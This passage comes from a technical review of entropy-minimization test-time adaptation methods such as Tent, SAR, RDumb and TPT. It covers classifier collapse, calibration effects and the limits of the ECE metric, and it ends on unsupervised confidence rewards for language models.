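Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to expectation–maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and refitting the clusters to their points. Tent's predictions serve as the assignments, and the trained network supplies good starting clusters. Unlike expectation–maximization, Tent also moves the points. In a small simulation where the points could move, well-placed starting centers led to the correct clusters. When the researchers displaced the starting centers, the clusters looked good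 at first but ended up mixing the classes.

To test this account on real images, the researchers ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three sets of damaged ImageNet photographs. They limited the analysis to 16 broad classes, sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters, and tracked two measures.

The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the clusters are. For each image it compares $a$, the average distance to the other images in its cluster, with $b$, the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster:

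$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An image with $a = 2$ and $b = 8$ scores 0.75. If its cluster tightens until $a = 1$, it scores 0.875. The score doesn't depend on the true labels, so a tight cluster of mixed cats and dogs would also score well.

Shift distance measures how far the clusters are from where the network originally put each class. The researchers computed the average embedding of each class for undamaged photographs, which stood in for the training data. They paired these averages with the cluster centers to make the distances as small as possible, then took the mean distance across the pairs.

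On each dataset, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

| | While accuracy rises | While accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Rises | Rises |
| Shift distance | Changes little, sometimes falls | Grows |
| Correlation with the change in accuracy | 0.70 for silhouette score | −0.79 for shift distance |

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, the datasets whose clusters tightened most tended to gain the most accuracy. Once accuracy began to fall, it tended to fall most on the datasets whose clusters drifted furthest. This fits the idea that tighter clusters help as long as they stay where the fixed final layer can classify them correctly. But both findings are correlations across datasets, so they don't prove that drift causes the loss.

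Tent lowers entropy in both phases, so the point at which accuracy starts to fall cannot be detected from entropy alone. The number of steps before accuracy peaks varies with the data, and the researchers needed labels to find it. Shift distance would be a better way to detect the decline, but measuring it requires training data that users of Tent usually don't have. Press and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation.

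This decline doesn't always happen. Press and colleagues note that Tent lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images. Guha Majumdar and Saha also saw no collapse on CIFAR-10-C, though they ran Tent for only 256 batches.

### Where the embeddings go

Adaptation brings embeddings back toward those of undamaged images, but new normalization statistics can produce nearly all of this effect without the entropy step. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared the average embedding of each class for clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.691 without adaptation, 0.988 with new normalization statistics and 0.990 with Tent. The entropy step therefore did almost nothing to realign the classes, which agrees with the small changes in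 shift distance that Press and colleagues measured while accuracy was rising. In their abstract, however, Press and colleagues make the stronger claim that entropy minimization moves the new images close to the training images.

Wang and colleagues' comparison is harder to fit with the two-phase account. On noisy CIFAR-100 images, new normalization statistics made the features more like those of clean images, but Tent did not. It moved them toward the features of a network that had adapted using the true labels. The results may be compatible, since features can change in scale without changing direction, and cosine similarity measures only direction. Even so, similarity to clean-image features can't be all that matters, because Tent was more accurate than normalization alone.

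How close an image's embedding is to the final layer's weights for the correct class may matter more. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du et al., 2025) measured the distance from each embedding to the weights for each class. Misclassified images were closer to the weights of the wrong class than to those of the correct one. This is almost true by definition, since the final layer picks the class whose weights fit best. More informatively, the gap between the two distances widened as the corruption became more severe.

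Nielen and colleagues agree that entropy minimization tightens clusters, but they trace its failures to classes that had merged before adaptation began. Their account also helps explain why skipping high-entropy images as unreliable, as many of Tent's successors do, often works even though Tent didn't depend on the low-entropy ones in the removal experiments. They point out that high-entropy images lie near the boundaries between classes, where many have crossed to the wrong side. Skipping them leaves a gap along the boundary, which helps merged clusters separate again.

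Even runs of the same method can reach nearly the same entropy with very different accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a successor to Tent, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. DeYO adapted to one image at a time, which is an especially unstable setting. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in all five runs, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, and the most accurate run had the second-highest entropy.

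## Why do the same classifiers later collapse onto a few classes?

Tent's objective has a trivial solution, which is to give every image the same label with complete certainty. This lowers entropy as far as labeling every image correctly would, and it may be easier to reach because it takes only one change that affects all images alike, such as a large boost to one class's score.

A collapsed classifier also tends to stay collapsed, because the push an entropy step gives each raw score, $p_i(\log p_i + H)$, is zero when one class has all the probability. The push is also zero when all classes are equally likely, but *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) points out that a trained classifier doesn't start there.

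### How an entropy step favors the leading class

Kang and Guo prove that an entropy-minimization step on the raw scores always widens the lead of the top class. The step changes the score of class $i$ in proportion to $g_i = p_i(\log p_i + H)$. Entropy is a weighted average of the values $-\log p_i$, so when class 1 ranks first and some class $j$ has a lower probability, $H$ is larger than the smallest of these values, $-\log p_1$. That makes $\log p_1 + H$ positive, and the score of class 1 rises. If $\log p_j + H$ is zero or negative, the score of class $j$ doesn't rise. If it is positive, both factors of $g_j$ are positive but smaller than those of $g_1$, so the score of class $j$ rises by less.

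The proof assumes each image's scores can change independently. Tent can change them only through scales and shifts shared by all images, so an image's top class can change, which is how Tent corrects mistakes. But if every image in a batch has the same top class, they all push the shared scales and shifts toward a wider lead for that class.

For this case Kang and Guo derive a lower bound. The inequality above implies that the top probability of any prediction is at least $e^{-H}$. If class $k$ ranks first for every image in a batch, averaging over the batch gives

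$$\bar p_k \ge \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)\Bigr).$$

If all images in a batch share a top class, a mean entropy of 1 nat implies that this class averages a probability of at least 37% across the batch. The minimum rises to 61% at 0.5 nats and 90% at 0.1 nats. The bound can fail when the images have different top classes. For example, a batch of half cats and half dogs can also have a mean entropy of 0.1 nats, with each class averaging 50%.

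### Prediction bias

Collapse can start from a batch whose images don't all have the same top class. Nielen and colleagues trace it to prediction bias, a skew in the predicted class shares that exists before adaptation begins.

Suppose a batch has two cats and two dogs, but noise makes one dog look like a cat. The classifier labels three images "cat" and one "dog", each with 73% confidence. For simplicity, suppose adaptation can only add the same number $b$ to every image's cat score. If $d$ is the lead of the cat score over the dog score and $p$ is the probability of cat, each image pushes $b$ in proportion to $d\,p(1-p)$. Three images push it up by 0.20 each and one pushes it down by 0.20, so $b$ rises. Once $b$ passes 1, the label of the image labeled "dog" changes to "cat", and that image pushes $b$ up too.

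In the earlier tissue and photograph tests, the classifier collapsed in the two cases where one class started far above its true share. Normal tissue initially made up 85.0% of predictions at one hospital, against a true 49.6%, and geysers made up 25.5% of predictions in fog, against a true 0.2%. At the other hospital, a smaller bias toward normal tissue shrank, so entropy minimization doesn't always amplify a bias. The example with cats and dogs may explain why. An image with 99% confidence pushes $b$ by only about 0.05, so a few uncertain images on one side can outweigh many certain ones on the other.

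According to Nielen and colleagues, the bias arises when new images move the features of one class across a fixed decision boundary. In one failed case, more than half the tumor images had crossed to the normal side. Entropy minimization then pulled this mixed group closer together as if it were a single class.

They tested this explanation by weighting each image in inverse proportion to the share of images with the same predicted label. In the cat and dog example, this makes the opposing pushes cancel at the start. Ordinary Tent fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, on many pairs of hospitals, while the reweighted version never did. Average accuracy, with both classes counted equally, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with reweighting. Tent's average stayed close to the unadapted one only because gains at some hospitals offset collapse at others.

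Kang and Guo found a similar pattern in vision–language models, which label an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. Damage to the images made their features more alike. In one test, adding noise to photographs raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.79 to 0.92. If the features are similar enough, every image gets the same top class, and the bound applies. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models they tested. On the types of damage where it collapsed, the most common predicted label covered 61% to 96% of the images on average, although its true share was 10%.

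### Small batches, large gradients and weak models

The way images arrive can also trigger collapse. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested Tent on severely damaged ImageNet photographs under three difficult conditions, using two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy.

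| | ResNet-50, batch normalization | ResNet-50, group normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent, images sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| Tent, one image per batch | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Tent, 15 types of damage mixed | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |

Batch normalization uses statistics of the whole batch, so if a batch contains only dogs, subtracting its mean removes much of what identifies them as dogs. This can ruin a classifier even without entropy minimization. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), a classifier got 70.8% of undamaged photographs right. When it processed them one class at a time, its accuracy fell 70.0 points both with Tent and with new normalization statistics but no entropy minimization.

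Group normalization and the layer normalization in the transformer avoid this problem by using statistics from one image at a time. As the table shows, they make Tent more stable but don't always prevent collapse. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent with group normalization on very noisy images, the size of the gradient jumped as the predictions converged on one class, then dropped to almost zero. With moderate noise, the gradient stayed stable and the classifier did not collapse. They concluded that a few images with large gradients can destabilize the whole classifier, although the timing alone doesn't establish whether the jump caused the collapse or resulted from it.

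*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds weak starting models to the list of triggers, because a model that is usually wrong provides unreliable gradients. On noisy images sorted by class, a small vision transformer fell from 1.8% accuracy to 0.3% with Tent. But starting accuracy doesn't reliably predict collapse. A larger transformer rose from only 8.1% to 22.9%, while a ResNet-50 with group normalization fell from 18.6% to 2.9%.

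### Skipping uncertain images and seeking flat minima

Niu and colleagues designed SAR to limit the damage from large gradients. It skips images whose entropy is more than 40% of the maximum (a threshold of 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes). These images often have large gradients, and it is easier to set a threshold for entropy than for gradient size because entropy's range is known in advance.

SAR also steers the weights toward a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the entropy. It estimates which small change would raise entropy the most, then computes the gradient at the changed weights instead of the current ones. A large update in the wrong direction should then do less harm. A third component resets the classifier when its entropy gets very low.

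In a separate set of runs on images sorted by class, the researchers added these components one at a time.

| | ResNet-50, group normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization alone | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| Skipping uncertain images | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| Also seeking flat minima | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| Also resetting at very low entropy | 37.0% | 58.2% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. In the main comparison, SAR lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 from 40.4% to 23.9% on images with snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on images with elastic distortion. Kang and Guo found a worse case with the vision–language model ConvNeXt-CLIP. Its accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images was 64.2% without adaptation, 41.5% with Tent and 11.9% with SAR, though they didn't tune the methods for this model. The filter can't exclude confident mistakes, because their entropy is low.

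### Very low entropy as an alarm

SAR is designed to lower the entropy of a classifier's predictions, but it also keeps a moving average of that entropy and restores the original scales and shifts when the average drops below a small threshold. Niu and colleagues chose this reset rule because a collapsed classifier's predictions have almost no entropy.

The rule raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost, and didn't change it on the other 13 types of damage.

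The rule is plausible for badly damaged photographs, because even a good classifier should be unsure about many of them. On easy images, the same threshold could reset a classifier that is certain and right. The rule can also miss a failure. With it in place, the ResNet-50 got only 22.5% of the snow images right, far below its accuracy without adaptation.

The size of the weights is also a poor warning of collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that weights keep growing during entropy minimization, but grow explosively only after accuracy has collapsed.

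### Resetting on a schedule

Press and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, restoring the original classifier at fixed intervals whether or not the adapted one shows signs of trouble. They built streams of 7.5 million damaged ImageNet photographs in which one type of damage gradually gives way to another. They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted classifier, so their definition includes more than narrowing to a few classes.

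Their method, RDumb, is ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps. ETA is a variant of Tent that skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. The table gives average accuracy for streams at three levels of difficulty.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
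| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

New normalization statistics alone improved accuracy at every level, so entropy minimization must have made Tent collapse here. Resets work well because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy on a new type of damage peaked after about 200 steps, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact reset interval mattered little in a separate test, where accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

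*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each scheduled reset, and argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case.

 

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) found that irregular changes in image damage make this worse. The paper added scheduled resets to ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. On a hard stream, the resets raised accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when the damage changed at regular intervals, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the intervals were random.

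Lim and colleagues instead reset the classifier when its predictions for a batch are more concentrated on a few classes than the running average. They restore only the layers nearest the output, and restore more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. On the hard streams, ROID reached 22.2% accuracy with these resets and 15.4% with scheduled ones. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when entropy or the distribution of predictions changes, and it gained 2 to 3 points over RDumb on the medium streams.

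Accuracy depends critically on how the concentration is measured. Lim and colleagues average the raw scores over the batch and convert the averages to probabilities. When they averaged the probabilities instead, as in the usual definition of marginal entropy, accuracy on the hard streams was only 0.69%. They suggest that averaging raw scores gives more weight to very confident predictions, which contribute most to collapse.

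Predictions can also concentrate on a few classes because the batch contains only a few, and without labels there is no sure way to distinguish this from collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that this ambiguity matters little because, in one of their tests, a lower threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets.

Comparing these results across papers requires some caution. EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty for moving weights far from their original values, got 8.7% on the hard streams in Press and colleagues' tests but 0.8% in Lim and colleagues' tests.

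### Preserving the order of entropies

Other remedies change the objective so that a classifier can't minimize it through certainty alone. Han and colleagues hide increasing portions of each image, starting with the parts that receive the most attention in a vision transformer. Predictions usually become less accurate and less certain as more of the object is hidden. The method trains the classifier to match its predictions for heavily masked versions to those for less masked ones. It also adds a penalty unless the less masked version has lower entropy by a set margin. A classifier that gave every version the same certain answer would still incur this penalty.

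On a sequence of 15 types of damage, the method had an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% for Tent and 45.2% for SAR. It was less reliable on the long streams. Lim and colleagues report 66.2% accuracy on the easy streams, compared with 54.9% for the unadapted transformer, but 11.0% on the hard ones, compared with 14.8%. The results on the hard streams also varied greatly between runs.

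### Asymmetric architectures

ZeroSiam adds one small layer just before the final layer and computes two predictions for each image, $p^o$ with the added layer and $p^r$ without it. It minimizes

$$H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions and training treats $p^r$ as a fixed target. The added layer starts out by passing features through unchanged. Because it is so simple, it quickly picks up shortcuts such as boosting one class for every image. The two predictions then differ, and the second term penalizes the difference.

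On images sorted by class, average accuracy across five models was 29.0% without adaptation, 30.9% with Tent, 38.8% with SAR and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. Chen and colleagues also adapted the models one image at a time, using only images the models had initially misclassified. Accuracy on the full set reached 52.0% with ZeroSiam but fell to 21.7% with Tent. In the similar experiment described earlier, Tent kept most of its gain without the correctly classified images, but that experiment used larger batches and milder noise.

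When the types of damage were mixed, EATA did better than ZeroSiam on one model (41.3% against 39.3%), and a filtering method called DeYO did better than ZeroSiam on another (59.4% against 57.1%).

Chen and colleagues say that the asymmetry rules out collapsed solutions, and they prove under certain assumptions that training settles at an entropy above zero. But collapse still minimizes the objective, because both terms are zero when both predictions give the same class a probability of 1 for every image. Any protection against collapse must therefore come from the path training takes.

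### Rewarding high marginal entropy

The most direct remedy is to reward varied predictions across images. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) combines a term that rewards confident predictions with one that pulls the average prediction toward a chosen class distribution. If that distribution is uniform, the second term maximizes marginal entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction.

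In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), both a marginal-entropy term and a different penalty on uneven class shares reduced collapse where Tent failed. On one type of noise, accuracy was 6.1% with Tent and 43.0% with the class-share penalty. But variety terms aren't always strong enough. When Press and colleagues tested the 2021 method on their long streams, it averaged lower accuracy than the unadapted classifier at all three difficulty levels.

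A marginal-entropy term can also reward mistakes when the true classes are unbalanced. Take a batch of 90 cats and 10 dogs. A classifier that labels them all correctly with full certainty has a marginal entropy of 0.325. An equally certain classifier that mislabels 40 of the cats as dogs has a marginal entropy of 0.693, so it scores better on the combined objective even though it is 60% accurate.

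Methods that balance predicted classes by reweighting images have the same problem. ROID includes such weights, and Nielen and colleagues found that it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.4% to 2.7% on images sorted by class. With one image per batch, accuracy was 0.1%. The results depend on the model, since ROID reached 86.4% on the sorted images with a vision transformer. Nielen and colleagues' own reweighting method got 42.2% there with its default setting, less than Tent's 53.0%. Averaging the predicted class shares over more batches raised this to 56.2%.

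The objective has another weakness when the predictions in a batch are nearly identical. Marginal entropy then nearly equals the average entropy per image, so the two terms almost cancel. Whether the classifier gives every image a 60% or a 99% probability of cat, the mutual information is zero, so the objective does not penalize a shift from 60% to 99%.

Kang and Guo address this with a stronger pull on the average prediction. Their method, CAMA, minimizes

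$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is a reference class distribution. They prove that if all predictions are identical and $\lambda$ is above 1, the best solution gives every class some probability. They estimate $\pi$ from the first few batches, using the order in which the unadapted model ranks the classes, because the ranks carry less of the initial bias than the probabilities do.

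On damaged CIFAR-10 images, CAMA raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.5%, almost exactly what it achieved with the true class shares as the reference. With the model's average probabilities as the reference, accuracy was only 68.0%. But the formula for $\pi$ keeps the reference close to uniform, since no class can get more than about 1.17 times the share of another. On a balanced test set, a near-uniform reference is already close to the true shares, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that CAMA can estimate the shares in an unbalanced one.

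## What does entropy minimization do to calibration?

A classifier that avoids collapse can still become badly overconfident. Suppose a classifier gets 55% of its images right with an average confidence of 57%, and adaptation raises its accuracy to 60% and its average confidence to 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 2 percentage points to 25.

This change helps a user who needs only the top label, but it may hurt one who relies on the probabilities. If there are two classes and the classifier is equally confident about every image, its log loss rises from 0.689 to 0.856.

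Accuracy and calibration can change in different directions, as in the Australian example, because entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. Raising confidence from 57% to 85% lowers the entropy of a two-class prediction from 0.683 to 0.423, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Entropy is lowest when the classifier is certain about every image, but such a classifier is calibrated only if it makes no mistakes.

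### Image classifiers

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured accuracy and ECE on severely damaged ImageNet photographs. The table gives averages over 15 types of damage for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization and for a vision transformer, which has no batch statistics to replace.

| | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer accuracy | Transformer ECE |
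|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| SAR | 44.0% | 10.3% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |

New normalization statistics alone cut the unadapted ResNet-50's ECE from 12.6% to 2.7%. Tent's entropy step then raised it to 8.5% while adding 9.4 points of accuracy. Tent's ECE is therefore still lower than the unadapted model's, even though the entropy step made calibration worse. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, new statistics cut the ResNet-50's ECE from 17.7% to 13.4%, and the entropy step raised it again to 17.8%.

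The entropy step lowered the ResNet-50's ECE by up to 2 points for fog, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, where Tent was more than 50% accurate. The classifier may have been underconfident on these images, in which case making its predictions somewhat more confident would help. The transformer's average ECE rose by only 1.3 points, and half of that came from a single type of noise.

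EATA was more accurate than Tent but had a much higher ECE, probably because it adapted for longer. Tan and colleagues reset Tent for each type of damage but ran SAR and EATA through all 15 without a reset. On Gaussian noise, the first type, the ResNet-50's ECE was 10.5% with EATA and 11.7% with Tent. On JPEG compression, the last, it was 13.9% with EATA and 4.0% with Tent. With CoTTA, which trains a classifier to match an average of its own recent versions, ECE rose from 3.6% on the first type to 35.9% on the last.

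### Prompt tuning of vision–language models

OpenAI's vision–language model CLIP classifies an image by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Manli Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the numbers that encode the captions' opening words. For each image, TPT makes altered copies, keeps those with the lowest-entropy predictions and averages those predictions. It then updates these numbers once to lower the entropy of the average, classifies the original image and restores the starting prompt.

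Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, found that test-time prompt tuning (TPT) raises calibration error along with accuracy. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, report that TPT raised CLIP's average accuracy across ten sets of photographs from 63.4% to 64.6%, and its average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.7% to 11.7%. A second entropy-minimization step raised accuracy only to 64.7%, but raised ECE to 18.9%.

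TPT hurt calibration most where CLIP was least accurate. On aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where CLIP got fewer than half the images right, TPT raised ECE by 12 to 14 points. ECE fell from 5.5% to 4.5% on a set of everyday objects, where CLIP was already 93% accurate and extra confidence could do little harm.

In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on right and wrong answers separately. Entropy minimization lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 on the images that CLIP classified correctly and by 0.44 on those it misclassified. After adaptation, CLIP's average confidence in its wrong answers on the textures was 61%. *SoC* (2026), another paper on prompt tuning, cites earlier work that found the same trade-off in most ways of adapting vision–language models.

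Controlling the mix of predicted labels doesn't solve this problem. A classifier could label half of a balanced batch of cat and dog images "cat" and half "dog", and still be wrong about 40% of the images while certain of those labels. The "C" in CAMA stands for "calibrated", but the word refers to the method's reference class distribution. Kang and Guo report accuracy and class shares rather than ECE.

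### Rewarding agreement instead of certainty

One fix is to train the model to make consistent predictions rather than confident ones. Tan and colleagues' method, EATA-C, runs each image through the full network and through a reduced version that skips randomly chosen layers. It then trains the reduced version to move its prediction toward a blend of both predictions. The two versions share weights, so this also changes the full network. If both give "cat" a probability of 60%, the loss is zero and doesn't push either prediction toward 100%.

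EATA-C also penalizes overconfidence directly. A second term lowers the entropy of the reduced version's prediction, as Tent would, when the two versions choose the same label, and raises it when they choose different labels. Tan and colleagues tested the two terms separately on the vision transformer, resetting it for each type of damage.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 53.9% | 8.8% |
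| Entropy term only | 53.4% | 4.1% |
| Agreement term only | 65.6% | 3.3% |
| Both terms | 65.9% | 2.5% |

Raising entropy on disputed images halved Tent's ECE at almost the same accuracy. The agreement term accounted for nearly all the gain in accuracy. On the long stream without resets, the complete method reached 49.5% accuracy and 5.7% ECE with the ResNet-50. That is a much better combination than EATA's, but the ECE is still twice what new normalization statistics alone gave.

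Choi and colleagues use agreement between copies of an image. Let $p$ be the prediction for the original image and $p_{\text{aug}}$ the average prediction for the altered copies. Their method minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,p) = H(p_{\text{aug}}, p) - H(p_{\text{aug}}),$$

where $H(p_{\text{aug}}, p) = -\sum_k p_{\text{aug},k} \log p_k$ is the cross-entropy. The first term pulls the prediction for the original toward the average for the copies. The second rewards uncertainty in that average, so copies that disagree don't force the model to become confident.

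The method also adjusts the temperature of each copy's prediction before averaging. A copy with confidence $\alpha$ gets a temperature of $10 - 9.9\alpha$, which sharpens predictions above about 91% confidence and flattens the rest. In a test, the temperatures alone cut ECE from 9.8% to 8.7%, the new objective alone cut it to 6.2%, and the two together cut it to 3.7%.

This method lowered entropy by about 0.25 on correctly classified images and raised it by about 0.14 on misclassified ones. On the textures, average confidence was 73% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones. The method had no labels, so it must have told right answers from wrong ones by comparing predictions across copies of each image, which presumably varied more when the model was wrong. It can't detect an error if every copy gets the same confident wrong answer, and EATA-C can't detect one if both versions of its network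 give the same confident wrong answer.

### Spreading out the captions

Yoon and colleagues found another possible repair by comparing 80 fixed prompts for CLIP. Some prompts gave similar accuracy but very different ECE, and the better-calibrated ones had more widely spread caption embeddings. For $N$ classes with embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_N$ and average embedding $\bar t$, they measure the spread as

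$$\text{ATFD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert t_i - \bar t\,\rVert_2.$$

Among prompts with accuracy within 3% of the best, the correlation between this spread and ECE averaged −0.76 for a transformer version of CLIP and −0.70 for a ResNet version. Their method, C-TPT, adds a reward for spread to TPT's entropy loss. *O-TPT* (Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes the caption embeddings toward right angles with one another.

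Jang and colleagues doubt that spread itself causes the improvement. ECE was about 12% when they applied the entropy step and O-TPT's term one after the other, in either order, but 4.5% when they combined the two in a single update. They argue that the combined update steers the prompt toward a flat minimum, which SAR is also designed to find. A simpler possibility is that the added term takes up part of an update that would otherwise only lower entropy.

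Their own method, FPP, uses only the class names to prepare a starting prompt in a flat region before any test images arrive. The table compares the methods on the same ten sets of photographs.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4% | 4.7% |
| TPT | 64.6% | 11.7% |
| C-TPT | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| O-TPT | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| FPP | 65.4% | 4.1% |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | 65.7% | 3.7% |

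C-TPT and O-TPT mostly restore the calibration that CLIP had before adaptation, with some loss of accuracy. The two newest methods improve on unadapted CLIP in both respects, but only by about 2 points of accuracy and 1 point of ECE or less.

Calibration also depends on the starting prompt. With prompts already trained on labeled images, ECE was 18.4% for TPT and 7.9% for O-TPT. *A-TPT* (2025), which spreads the captions by angle, reports 3.6% in that setting.

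### Temperature scaling after adaptation

Raising the temperature after adaptation lowers confidence without changing the top label, so it keeps the gain in accuracy. In the two-class example at the start of this section, a temperature of 4.3 would lower confidence from 85% to 60%. Log loss would fall to 0.673, slightly below its value of 0.689 before adaptation.

Finding the right temperature requires knowing that accuracy is 60%, which takes labels. Engineers without labels for the new images might reuse a temperature from the old ones. Suppose the classifier was 90% confident and 80% accurate on the old images, which requires a temperature of 1.6. On the new images, this temperature lowers confidence from 85% to only 75%, still 15 points too high. It fails because the new images changed the accuracy and the adaptation changed the scores. Engineers can't determine the new accuracy from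 unlabeled outputs, for the same reason as in the flu example.

A single temperature may not be enough to calibrate a model across datasets, even with new labels. Jang and colleagues found that CLIP with O-TPT was overconfident on textures and satellite images but underconfident on photographs of scenes. Raising the temperature would improve calibration on the textures and satellite images but worsen it on the scenes.

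*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) applies temperature scaling to test-time prompt tuning. This method can be combined with other calibration methods, but it needs extra computation, and the paper tests it only on classification.

### The weaknesses of ECE

A useless classifier can have a very low ECE, like the model that forecast a 50% chance of rain every day. At the hospital where Tent labeled every image normal, and so missed every tumor, 49.6% of the images were normal. If the collapsed classifier had given each image a 50% probability of being normal, its ECE would have been only 0.4%.

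Tan and colleagues' results include a milder case. On images with defocus blur, the unadapted ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.8%, against 12.6% for Tent, but its accuracy was only 18.2%, against 29.9% for Tent. Reporting accuracy, log loss or resolution alongside ECE reveals when a low ECE accompanies poor predictions.

ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 82% confidence and gets 72 right, then makes another 100 at 88% confidence and gets 98 right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% reveals a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy in each half.

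Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence close to 80% on every image, and each image has its own bin. The gap is about 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, so ECE averages about 0.32. Researchers can check for both problems by repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins, or with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Log loss and the Brier score avoid both problems because they don't use bins.

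Errors can cancel even among predictions with the same confidence. A classifier that labels images "cat" or "dog" with 80% confidence might be right on 95% of its "cat" predictions and 65% of its "dog" predictions. If it predicts each equally often, its ECE is zero however narrow the bins are. Computing ECE separately for each predicted class would reveal the 15-point errors.

Finally, ECE covers only the top answer. Static calibration error (SCE) repeats the binning for the probability of every class and averages the results. In Jang and colleagues' tests, O-TPT's ECE was less than half of TPT's, but both had an average SCE of 1.15. Much of O-TPT's weaker result on SCE comes from the dataset of car models, where its SCE was 1.07 and the other methods had between 0.22 and 0.25. Without the cars, the averages would be 1.16 for O-TPT and 1.25 for TPT, still a much smaller difference than in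 ECE.

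## Can a language model improve by training on its own confidence?

Training a language model to be more confident often improves its mathematics and coding for a while. The idea is the same as in Tent. The model gets problems without answers, and training favors its most confident responses. On some models, the early gains match those from training on correct answers. With longer training, accuracy usually falls while confidence keeps rising.

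### Rewards that need no answer key

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a problem, a formula gives each response a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Normally the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collected the alternatives that researchers have used instead, including these four:

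| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H(\pi_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_t(y_t)$, or its logarithm |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution for token $t$, $y_t$ is the token it produced, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

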